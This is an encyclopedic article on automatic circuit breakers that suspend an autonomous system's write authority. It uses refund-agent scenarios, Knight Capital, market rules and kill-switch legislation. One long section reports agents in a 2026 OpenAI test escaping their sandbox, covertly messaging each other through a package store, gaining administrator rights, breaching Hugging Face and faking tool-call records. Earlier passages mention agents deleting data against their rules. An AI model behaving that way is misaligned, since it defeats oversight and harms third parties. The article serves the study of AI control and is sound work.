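# Circuit breakers that automatically suspend an autonomous system's authority to write

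## What a circuit breaker for write authority is

A circuit breaker for write authority is a safety mechanism that suspends an autonomous system's power to change anything outside itself. An autonomous system is a program or machine that acts without a person approving each step. The breaker sits outside the system and repeatedly tests a stated condition that must hold at every moment, which engineers call an invariant. If a test fails, the breaker withdraws the system's write authority until a reset, though the system may well keep running in the meantime.

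Interest in such breakers has grown with AI agents, which are programs that use large language models to plan a task and carry it out by calling tools, for instance to send an e-mail, change a database or pay a bill. The idea is much older than AI agents, and most of its vocabulary comes from house wiring, stock exchanges and web services.

### Why writing and not reading

Write authority is the power to change state outside the system itself, for example by editing records or files, moving money, changing configurations, or sending messages. Read access is risky too, since an agent that can see customer records can leak them. But a leak usually requires a write, because the agent has to send the data somewhere.

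Other writes do harm directly, and many cannot be undone. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the controls in agent software, gives the examples of a delivered e-mail and a captured payment, which a person cannot reverse by rejecting the action afterwards. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) lists two deletions from the same year. An agent from the coding-tool company Cursor deleted a company's database despite rules against destructive actions, and an OpenClaw agent deleted the entire inbox of a safety researcher at Meta.

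American banks distinguished between read and write access to customer accounts in October 2026. Citi does not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026), but customers can still grant certain providers read-only access. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that several institutions let approved apps fetch balances and transaction histories but not transfer money. The investor David Sacks, who wanted the banks to support such agents, called full write access "a different risk category" in remarks that The Blaze reprinted.

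Designs for agents inside companies also separate access to data from permission to act. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a plan for agents that maintain server clusters, lets an agent read anything in the live environment on its own, requires a person's approval for changes, and forbids deletion. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish access control, which governs what data a system may see, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The phrase "write authority" appears in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), where one rule is that an agent never issues itself such authority.

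*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds another reason why a fixed list of permissions is not enough. It distinguishes capability, what an agent is able to do, from justified authority, what its operators have grounds to let it do. Those grounds can disappear while the agent is working. A breaker is a blunt response that suspends the agent's authority to write without changing its capability.

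### One trip through the five parts

For example, a shop might let an AI agent issue refunds. The shop keeps a ledger with a row for every payment and refund. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and requests refunds through a payments service.

Such agents have gone wrong in practice. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026), an article from the technology-services company Kyndryl, mentions a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* gives a fuller, third-hand account from a CNBC report on what IBM calls "silent failure at scale". One customer received an improper refund and left a good review. The agent, built to collect good reviews, kept approving refunds for weeks before anyone caught it.

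A breaker on the shop's agent has five parts: a reading of the state, a trip condition, a latch, an enforcement point and a reset. Suppose the invariant is that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. The ledger shows an $80 payment for order 1041. At 14:02 the agent correctly refunds the $80. At 14:05 the customer writes again and the agent sends another $80.

The reading comes from a small monitoring program that runs under an account the agent cannot use. Each time the ledger gains a row, the monitor fetches the totals for the order in that row. It takes them from the ledger because the agent's summary of its own work may contain the same mistake as the refund. For order 1041, the totals are $80 paid and $160 refunded.

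The trip condition is the exact test the monitor applies to those totals, in this case whether the sum refunded is greater than the sum paid. The invariant describes how things should be, while the trip condition must be something a machine can evaluate, and not every invariant can be turned into such a test. The test result can also fail to match whether the invariant currently holds. If refunds took an hour to reach the ledger, the invariant would be broken for an hour before the test came out true.

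Here the trip condition is true immediately, so the latch changes state. The latch is a single stored field that reads "closed" while writes are allowed and "open" once the breaker has tripped. (The terms come from electrical usage, in which an open circuit carries no current.) Suppose the customer's bank returns the second refund at 14:20 and the total falls back to $80. The trip condition is now false, but the field still reads "open". Without the latch, the agent would regain its authority without anyone having looked into the cause. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a weaker operation, a "pause", which suspends an agent until a given condition is met or an optional timeout expires, then lets it resume from the same point. A pause with a timeout can therefore end while the fault remains.

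The enforcement point is a gateway through which every request from the agent to the payments service, the order database and the outgoing mail must pass. Before it forwards a request, the gateway looks up the latch. At 14:06 the agent asks to refund order 1042, a return that meets all the shop's rules, and the gateway refuses this one as well, because the breaker has withdrawn the agent's authority and not just the one bad refund. The agent can still look up orders and draft replies for the staff to send. If the agent also holds a password for the payments service, however, it has a way round the gateway and the latch is useless. (A gateway is only one way to take authority away; another is a permission that lapses unless something renews it.)

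The reset happens at 15:30, when a manager reads the record of the trip, finds that the agent had treated the customer's second message as a new return, corrects the agent's instructions and sets the latch back to "closed".

The breaker tripped too late to stop the second $80 refund. A breaker that added each requested refund to the ledger's total and checked the result before payment would have stopped that one too. *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026), an article for software developers, recommends checks both before and after each tool call. A "preflight" function runs before the call and returns allow, pause or halt, and a "postcheck" scans the result. The sample code halts an agent once it has used up 25 tool calls or 120 seconds, or at the first text that looks like a secret access key. Its latch is weak because the counters belong to one run of the agent, and a request for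 a forbidden tool returns "halt" without changing them. The stop therefore lasts only if the surrounding program acts on the "halt" and ends the run.

### Where the name comes from

Thomas Edison described an early circuit breaker in a patent application of 1879, and a forerunner of today's household type followed in 1924. In a common household model, excess current either heats a metal strip until it bends or strengthens the pull of a coil. Either one releases a catch, and a spring pulls the contacts apart. The current stays off until somebody pushes the lever back, whereas a fuse must be replaced after it blows. Many breakers trip even if someone holds the lever in the "on" position, so nobody can use the lever to keep the power on during a fault.

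Stock markets borrowed the term after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6%, in a day. Staff of the federal Working Group on Financial Markets later cited that fall as the origin of the rules. A presidential commission under Nicholas Brady called for "circuit-breaker mechanisms" the following January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). The halts took effect in October 1988. A fall of 250 points from the previous close would stop trading for one hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator. The halts covered stocks, options and index futures together, so traders could not avoid them by switching from one to another, and trading resumed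 once the set time had passed. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said he hoped never to see one triggered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. The first halt came on 27 October 1997, after the lower limit had been raised to 350 points, and its effect on prices is still debatable.

Software engineers know the term from Michael Nygard's 2007 book *Release It!*, where it applies to a program that depends on another program across a network. When the remote program stops answering, every caller ties up resources while waiting for a timeout, until the callers fail too. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, shows the solution in code. In the closed state, calls go through and the breaker counts timeouts. Each success resets the count to zero, and at five the breaker opens. In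 the open state, every call gets an immediate error and none reaches the failing service. After a waiting period, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the wait begins again. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* instead requires a set number of consecutive successes before the breaker closes.

Nygard's breaker protects a caller from a failing service and gives the service some relief, whereas a breaker on write authority protects the world from the caller. A team that reuses a library written for Nygard's purpose can easily miss two consequences of this difference. First, his breaker trips on errors, and the refund agent produces none because the payments service accepts each duplicate refund and reports success. The failure count would stay at zero all weekend. Second, a trial call to a web service in the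 half-open state risks at most another timeout, but a trial refund is a real payment, and its success proves only that the payments service works.

AI research also uses the term "circuit breaker" for methods that interrupt a language model's harmful outputs. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) presents representation rerouting, a training method that alters the model's internal representations of harmful content. A variant monitors the representations without altering them and stops the output when it detects harmful ones. Both methods act on what a model generates without withdrawing any permission, so a refund agent trained this way could still overpay customers while producing only harmless text.

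### The breaker and its neighbours

Products and articles use the names of different safeguards interchangeably, but one incident can show how they differ. Suppose the Saturday error persists. From 14:05, the agent wrongly refunds $80 every minute, alternating between orders it has already refunded and orders too old to qualify. The breaker trips on the first of these payments, so the shop loses $80.

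A guard refuses one forbidden action and leaves the system free to attempt others. If the shop has a guard that compares each refund with the order's payment, it blocks the refund of 14:05 and so does better than the breaker on that payment. It then allows the refund of 14:06, because that refund is set against an old order whose full payment is still available to cover it. In the first hour the guard blocks 30 refunds and lets 30 through, at a cost of $2,400. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a familiar type of guard, in which the software running the agent logs each request for an irreversible call, obtains an approval or a denial, carries out the call if approved and logs the result. A denial applies only to that call. *Stop Means Stop* reports a worse case, in which an agent takes several actions in the same step. In every framework tested that had an approval gate before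 execution, a parallel action went ahead while another waited for approval.

Guards and breakers work well together. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a breaker that opens after repeated refusals by the policy checks, after repeated failed repairs of the same object, or when a change does not improve the signal that prompted it. A human then takes over the incident. With this design, the shop's guard would refuse the duplicates, and the repeated refusals would open the breaker.

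With a rate limit of ten refunds an hour, the shop loses at most $800 an hour, but the losses can continue and reach $19,200 a day. According to threedots.tech's *Circuit Breaker*, operators set a rate limit before any trouble occurs, while a breaker acts after it detects failures. The latch matters at least as much as this difference in timing. A breaker can use the same count as its trip condition, so that the eleventh request within an hour stops all refunds and limits the loss to $800.

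A watchdog timer acts when an expected signal stops. The agent sends a "heartbeat" at regular intervals, and if one doesn't arrive in time, the watchdog treats the agent as faulty and typically restarts it. On this Saturday the heartbeats arrive on time, so the watchdog does nothing. A watchdog could even make matters worse by restarting an agent that crashed while overpaying, because the agent might then resume overpaying. In *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents run on code written by a language model, the supervising software restarts a crashed agent with its saved state. After repeated crashes it waits longer before each restart, up to an hour, but it keeps restarting the agent.

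A kill switch, which either a person or a machine may trigger, differs from a breaker in that it stops the whole system. At 14:06, on a busy afternoon, it would stop the order lookups and drafted replies as well as the refunds. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to halt them. The article's list of complications includes such disruption and the question of whether the vendor or the customer's management can use the switch. Banks reviewing kill switches for their internal agents in November 2026 were also testing backup processes for loans and fraud detection, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

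*AgentCity* (2026), a design for large groups of agents, has two levels of stop. It will "freeze" an agent that exceeds 40 tool calls or 120 messages on one task, keeping its memory intact for humans to examine, and it stops the entire mission after more than three freezes within 20 minutes. A threshold triggers the freeze, as with a circuit breaker, but the freeze halts everything the agent does, including reading, so it acts as a kill switch for that one agent.

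An alert only sends the shop's manager a message at 14:05, and the refunds continue until the manager reads it and steps in. By 14:50 the agent has made 45 undeserved payments, totaling $3,600. If the manager hasn't stepped in by nine on Monday morning, it has made 2,575, totaling $206,000.

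## Whether a machine or a person should decide to stop

An alert leaves a person to decide whether to stop the system, while a breaker acts on a decision people made earlier, when they wrote the trip condition. Over the shop's weekend, the total was $80 with a breaker and $206,000 with an alert, but that example assumes that the alarm is right and that nobody is at work to hear it.

The argument for automatic suspension has three premises: harm can build up faster than people respond, people often judge alarms unimportant, and a wrongful stop usually does less harm than a late one. If all three are true, the machine should stop the system first and people should look for the cause afterwards.

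Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, L the further loss if the system keeps running until a person stops it, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once is better on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means p is greater than C/(L + C). Suppose a needless stop costs the shop $200 in staff time. If the manager takes 45 minutes to act, L is $3,600, and the automatic stop is worthwhile as long as more than about 5% of trips are genuine. If the manager acts within a minute, L is $80, and more than 71% of trips would have to be genuine. If the manager dismisses a genuine alarm, L is larger because the losses continue until they are discovered some other way.

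### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the error began with a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that switched that code on. The old code had once counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled a customer's order, but Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005 without testing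 what remained.

Over about 45 minutes, the old code turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and its loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Nobody could have responded fast enough to prevent the whole loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but it had not connected that limit to the router. At the morning's average pace, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit almost immediately. A breaker tied to that limit would have held the loss to roughly $10 million at the average pace, even if it took a minute to act.

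Yet between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system also sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error in it. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The e-mails are therefore weak evidence that people dismiss alarms, since nobody at Knight seems to have considered them.

Once the market opened, senior staff noticed the positions growing. Their monitoring tool displayed the positions without the limits, issued no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and staff searched for the cause while the router kept trading.

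The staff made matters worse when they tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, because the old code then began to run on those servers too. The update was an obvious possible cause, and the same repair would have done little harm if the router had been cut off from the exchanges. This is a reason to stop first that doesn't depend on the three premises, because people who diagnose a fault while the system is still writing can add to the damage with each wrong guess.

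Knight already had automatic stops in another part of the business, where certain strategies in one trading group shut down when they exceeded limits on profit and loss. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk quoted prices based on leftover test data. It then made that desk's system stop quoting as soon as one of its quotes led to a trade. The SEC criticised such responses as too narrow, because each prevented only the exact problem that had just occurred. A breaker on the firm's total exposure would not have needed to identify the program at fault.

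### What Rule 15c3-5 requires to be automatic

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and it applied to Knight by the time of the accident. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject any order exceeding a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look erroneous in price or size or seem to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so its customers cannot loosen them.

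The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that risk checks must run automatically before an order reaches the exchange. A control that lets a forbidden order through and immediately sends a cancellation does not comply, because the order might trade before it is cancelled. Manual checks are enough only when no electronic system helps carry out the trade, for example when a floor broker takes the order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person.

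Nobody has to approve the block itself, but people still make the decisions before and after it. The broker chooses the thresholds and must be able to explain why each one meaningfully limits its exposure. After a threshold has blocked orders, the broker may change it if the circumstances justify the change, provided it follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons.

The rule requires a guard, not a breaker, and a guard would probably have been enough on 1 August. The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have refused the repeated orders one by one. But the SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

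### What OpenAI's staff decided in June and July 2026

Unlike the staff at Knight, who saw the problem but had no ready way to stop it, OpenAI's staff could have stopped their agents in the summer of 2026 and chose not to. The agents were taking part in an internal test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure that ability in full, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. They could fetch software packages from an internal store, but many of the agents were not supposed to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table is based on OpenAI's August technical report.

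| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package store, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found agents using the store as a message board and as a route into the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
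| 4–5 July | The store broke down under the agents' traffic. Responders found signs that someone had gained an administrator's control of it | They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | They had blocked the weaknesses they knew of | They reported the flaw to the store's developer and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | They did not yet know that agents had reached the internet again and then compromised Hugging Face | The tests continued |
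| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity at 12:03 UTC | They began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |

The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks after the advice of 27 June, so people had time to respond. They received the alarm, investigated it, found its source and judged that it did not warrant a stop. This is much better evidence that people dismiss alarms than Knight's unread e-mails are. One plausible explanation is that the test was meant to make agents attack computers, so an attack looked like part of the test.

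The staff did intervene on 5 July, and the restart two days later was a separate decision. By then they had removed the agents' shared credential and blocked the flaw the agents had exploited. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the importance of the message board. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company let the evaluations continue after both alerts. That is accurate for 27 June but slightly too harsh for 5 July, when the company shut down the store before resuming the evaluations.

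By 19 July, the harm was building up faster than people were responding. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, according to OpenAI's chronology, agents read 956 secrets stored on the company's systems and created an administrator account for themselves.

These two accidents do not show how often people wrongly dismiss an alarm. They are known because they ended badly, and companies seldom publish a technical report about an alarm that an engineer rightly ignored. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* likewise counts the warnings that came true. The premise that wrongful dismissal happens often therefore remains unproven. The events of June do show that it can happen at a company with monitoring tools, staff on call and a correct diagnosis.

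### What an automatic trip on 27 June would have needed to know

A breaker that tripped on any network scan would have been useless in this test, because agents that are supposed to find weaknesses will scan computers, and it would have constantly interrupted them. To tell a legitimate scan from the one on 27 June, the breaker would have needed a list of the machines and services each run was allowed to touch, and for what purpose, as well as a way to identify which run the scan came from. Many runs shared the same credential for the package store. With only a record of that credential, the breaker could not have identified the run responsible and would have had to suspend every run that used the store.

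A circuit breaker could have tripped without predicting the attack on Hugging Face or understanding what the agents were trying to achieve, because several simple conditions had already failed by 27 June. The agents were supposed to fetch packages from the store, so one possible invariant is that they never write to it. They first broke that condition on 20 April, almost ten weeks earlier. Another is that no run reaches the internet unless its settings permit it, which agents had broken by 26 May. A third is that no agent holds administrator rights over a shared service, which failed on 26 June, the evening before the alert.

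The message board shows why a permissions check would not have been enough. The agents posted their messages with a credential that OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw, so every message reached the store as an authorised write. A useful trip condition had to depend on what the agents did with their access.

These conditions are easy to write down after the event. But the ban on writing to the store follows from the store's purpose, which the engineers knew when they set it up, so no one had to foresee that agents would use it as a message board.

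A well-designed trip would have shut the store down on 27 June, eight days earlier than OpenAI did, but that might not have protected Hugging Face. After OpenAI shut the store down on 5 July, it repaired the flaws it had found and restarted the store, and the agents then found a different flaw in it. An earlier stop followed by the same repairs could have led to the same result. The trip would have helped only if somebody had asked, before the reset, why agents in a test were sending each other messages.

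### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI extended its use of monitoring software that examines the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security controls. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software flags a concern. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. If those people cannot prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

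The new rule changes the default from continuing, as the responders did on 27 June, to stopping unless they find a reason to continue. In terms of the earlier calculation, OpenAI now requires only a very low probability that an alarm is genuine to justify stopping. That makes sense for internal tests, because few people outside the company depend on them and a needless pause mostly just wastes time.

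If the rule had been in force on 19 July and the alert had counted as severe, the pause would have begun by 13:03 UTC, even if the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes. The agents read the 956 secrets 100 minutes later, at 14:43.

The rule's effect on 27 June is harder to judge. A scan had taken place, as the alert indicated, but the responders knew where it came from and did not think it called for a stop. A responder who reasons the same way today could declare the alert false within minutes and let the run continue. The rule helps when responders are unsure, but not when they are confident and wrong. It also depends on reliable records, and Casar cites the investigators' finding that some agents had faked records of their own tool calls.

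Half an hour is also far too long for some systems. At Knight's average rate of loss, it would have cost about $300 million. OpenAI's rule suits harm that develops over hours or days, and it would help a trading firm very little.

OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is the company's own reconstruction, and the page would have alerted people without stopping the agents. In August OpenAI was still building a fail-closed mechanism, which would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not respond within a short period. The company was also developing tools to halt all evaluations of a given type at once.

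In a letter to Casar and his colleague Doris Matsui, OpenAI wrote that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that people make the decision for now, but the end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

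OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system, already available in the service outside developers use to access OpenAI's models, that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when it identifies a possible problem. The review runs alongside the agent and does not hold up each action for approval, so a harmful action can take effect before the system stops the conversation. OpenAI warns developers that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and it advises them to keep requiring a person's approval before the agent takes actions with serious consequences.

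### The case for leaving the decision to people

People often have information that a monitoring program lacks. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty kettle and 200 customers request refunds within an hour. A breaker that allows ten refunds an hour will trip, although the manager knows why the number has risen and would have let the refunds continue. This is a strong objection to trip conditions that treat an unusual number as a sign of possible harm. It is much weaker against a condition such as "refunds on an order never exceed the payment", because a recall is no reason to refund the same kettle twice.

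Context can also mislead people. OpenAI's responders knew that the scan came from a security test, which may well have reassured them. Knight's staff knew that they had just updated the router, so they removed the code that was keeping seven servers safe. A machine that only compared the firm's positions with its limit would have made a better decision with less information.

The other main objection is that stopping a system could harm everyone who relies on it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing access to a model could disrupt the work of businesses that depend on it overnight. He expects economic harm if models are shut down too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies have more to lose because they are more likely to depend on the same few models.

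These warnings are about switching off a model that thousands of businesses use, and a wrongful stop does less harm when its scope is narrower. Withdrawing one agent's write authority affects only the people who depend on what that agent writes. In OpenAI's internal test, a false alarm would have done little harm, mainly delaying a measurement. The harm from wrongly stopping Knight's router would have fallen between these extremes. The router handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares, and customers would have had to send their orders elsewhere. A complete block on orders would also have prevented Knight from selling the shares it had bought by mistake, unless its traders had another way to reach the market.

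The premise that a wrongful stop does less harm than a late one holds only for some systems. A hospital that uses an agent to order urgent supplies might be harmed more by an hour's suspension than by several mistaken orders. Designers have to estimate both harms for their particular system, and they may decide to suspend only some of its writes.

Technology executives disagree about how much to rely on people to stop a system. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports kill switches under human control, while its co-founder Bill Gates calls such a switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Knight's experience suggests that monitoring is not enough either. Its senior staff could watch the positions grow on a screen, but the program displaying them was not connected to the router.

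### Laws that rely on a human order

Lawmakers have mostly tried to ensure that somebody can stop an AI system, and have left the decision to officials or operators. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as certain systems for hiring staff or assessing credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must then halt in a safe state, where it can remain without doing much harm. The article is also meant to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

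A company could comply with Article 14 while letting an automatic breaker suspend the system at once, as long as a person could also stop the system with the button. But the article does not specify when the overseer must press the button, so an overseer could receive a correct warning, as OpenAI's responders did, and let the system run.

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model from the EU market under Article 93, according to The Next Web. This power too requires a decision by officials, and it applies to a whole model rather than one agent's permissions.

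The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Companies that offer the most powerful AI systems would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities, and take account of the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

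Before an emergency order could be issued, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Once an order exists, the default under the bill is therefore to stop, much as the default under OpenAI's 30-minute rule is to pause while people are in doubt. Until then, the system keeps running unless the company stops it.

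The definition of an incident adds to the delay. One kind is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, a threshold that cannot be met until the harm has occurred. Other kinds can be detected before much damage is done, including interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Knight's router would not have fallen under the bill, but at its average pace it lost $100 million in about ten minutes. Had the damage test applied, officials would have begun their consultations only after that loss.

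The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether it would have applied to the incident that preceded it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. It excludes events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to find a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. But one could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live servers were not part of one.

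Politicians also disagree about who should give the order. Senator John Kennedy wants the companies that own the models, not the government, to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle. Requiring some kind of switch has broader support. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, backed the idea alongside Lieu in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

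Many organisations would have trouble stopping an autonomous system, whether a machine or a person gave the order. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had predicted. Most of these organisations will need to build a shutdown mechanism before they can choose whether a machine or a person should trigger it.

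## What an invariant is and which ones a breaker can enforce

Computer scientists developed the theory of invariants long before AI agents existed, to prove programs correct and contain code they did not trust. The theory shows that no breaker can enforce some reasonable requirements, such as that every customer eventually gets any refund they are owed.

### States, steps and invariants

A state is the value of everything that matters about a system at one moment. For a single order at the shop, the state can be just two numbers, the amount P that the customer has paid and the total R that the agent has refunded. A transition is one step from a state to the next, such as a refund of $40, which adds 40 to R. An execution is the sequence of states the system passes through in one run, and a state is reachable if some sequence of permitted transitions leads to it from the start.

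An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. The shop's invariant is R ≤ P. The shop has to either prove that its software can never break this invariant or test it while the software runs.

Most systems have too many reachable states to examine them all, but an inductive invariant makes doing so unnecessary. A condition is inductive if it is true at the start and no permitted step can change it from true to false. It therefore holds after any number of steps.

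Some conditions hold in every reachable state without being inductive. Suppose the shop's software also stores B, the balance still available for refunds on the order. It allows any refund up to B and then subtracts the amount from B. A $100 order starts with R at 0 and B at 100, so refunds can never exceed $100. But R ≤ P is not inductive. It holds when P is 100, R is 80 and B is 50, yet from that state the software would allow another $50 refund, bringing R to $130.

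The software never reaches that state because it maintains a stronger condition, R + B = P with B never below zero. Every refund subtracts its amount from B and adds it to R, so their sum stays the same, and no refund can exceed B. This condition is inductive, and it implies R ≤ P.

The stronger condition is useful in a breaker too. If a bug or a clerk's correction sets B to 50 when R is 80, a test of R ≤ P still passes until the next refund has gone out. A test of R + B = P fails immediately, before the shop has lost any money.

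### Conditions on an action, a state or a history

Suppose the shop limits each refund to $50, and a customer who paid $100 asks for three refunds of $40. The limit is a condition on a single action. Each request satisfies it, so the shop pays out $120, which is $20 more than the customer paid.

The condition R ≤ P applies to a state, so it can catch the third refund, but only if something stores R. A gateway that has only the current request cannot distinguish a first refund from a third, because that depends on the order's history. The usual solution is to add a variable that summarises this history, in this case a running total.

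*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives such checks a general form called a security automaton. This is an abstract machine with a set of states, at least one starting state, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the next state, if there is one, for each combination of state and input. Each action the system is about to take becomes an input. If the rule gives a next state, the action goes ahead and the automaton moves to that state. Otherwise, the action would violate the policy.

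For the $100 order, the automaton's state is the total refunded, T, which starts at 0. Each input is a refund of x dollars. If T + x is at most 100, the next state is T + x. Otherwise there is no next state.

| Request | T before | T + x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | 0 | 40 | Allowed, and T becomes 40 |
| Refund $40 | 40 | 80 | Allowed, and T becomes 80 |
| Refund $40 | 80 | 120 | No next state, so the gateway refuses |

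This automaton needs little memory, because T can take only 10,001 values if it counts in cents. Schneider notes that some conditions would need memory that grows without limit, but he expects the policies people want in practice to need only a modest amount.

Another of Schneider's examples allows a program to read files and send messages, but forbids it from sending a message once it has read a file. This rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the program can send only in the first.

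An automaton can enforce a policy only if its inputs include every action the policy covers. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the policy's designer has to find them all. The shop's agent might also give money back by issuing store credit or correcting a price. If the automaton counts only refunds, the shop will overpay even though T is correct.

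### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) divide the properties people demand of programs into two classes. They treat a property as the set of executions that satisfy it. A safety property holds if some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property holds if some "good thing" eventually does.

The formal definitions of safety and liveness depend on whether a violation can still be put right. A property is a safety property if, for every execution σ that violates it, there is a number i such that every continuation of the first i states of σ also violates it. A property is a liveness property if every partial execution has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

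"Refunds never exceed the payment" is a safety property, so nothing that happens after a violation can undo it. When the customer's bank returned the second $80 on order 1041, R ≤ P became true again, but the order had already violated the property. The breaker's latch likewise stays tripped after R ≤ P becomes true again.

"The shop eventually pays every valid claim" is a liveness property. However long a customer has waited, the agent could still pay tomorrow, so no record of events up to now can prove a violation and trigger a breaker. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If the shop must pay within three days, the record at the end of the third day shows whether it did.

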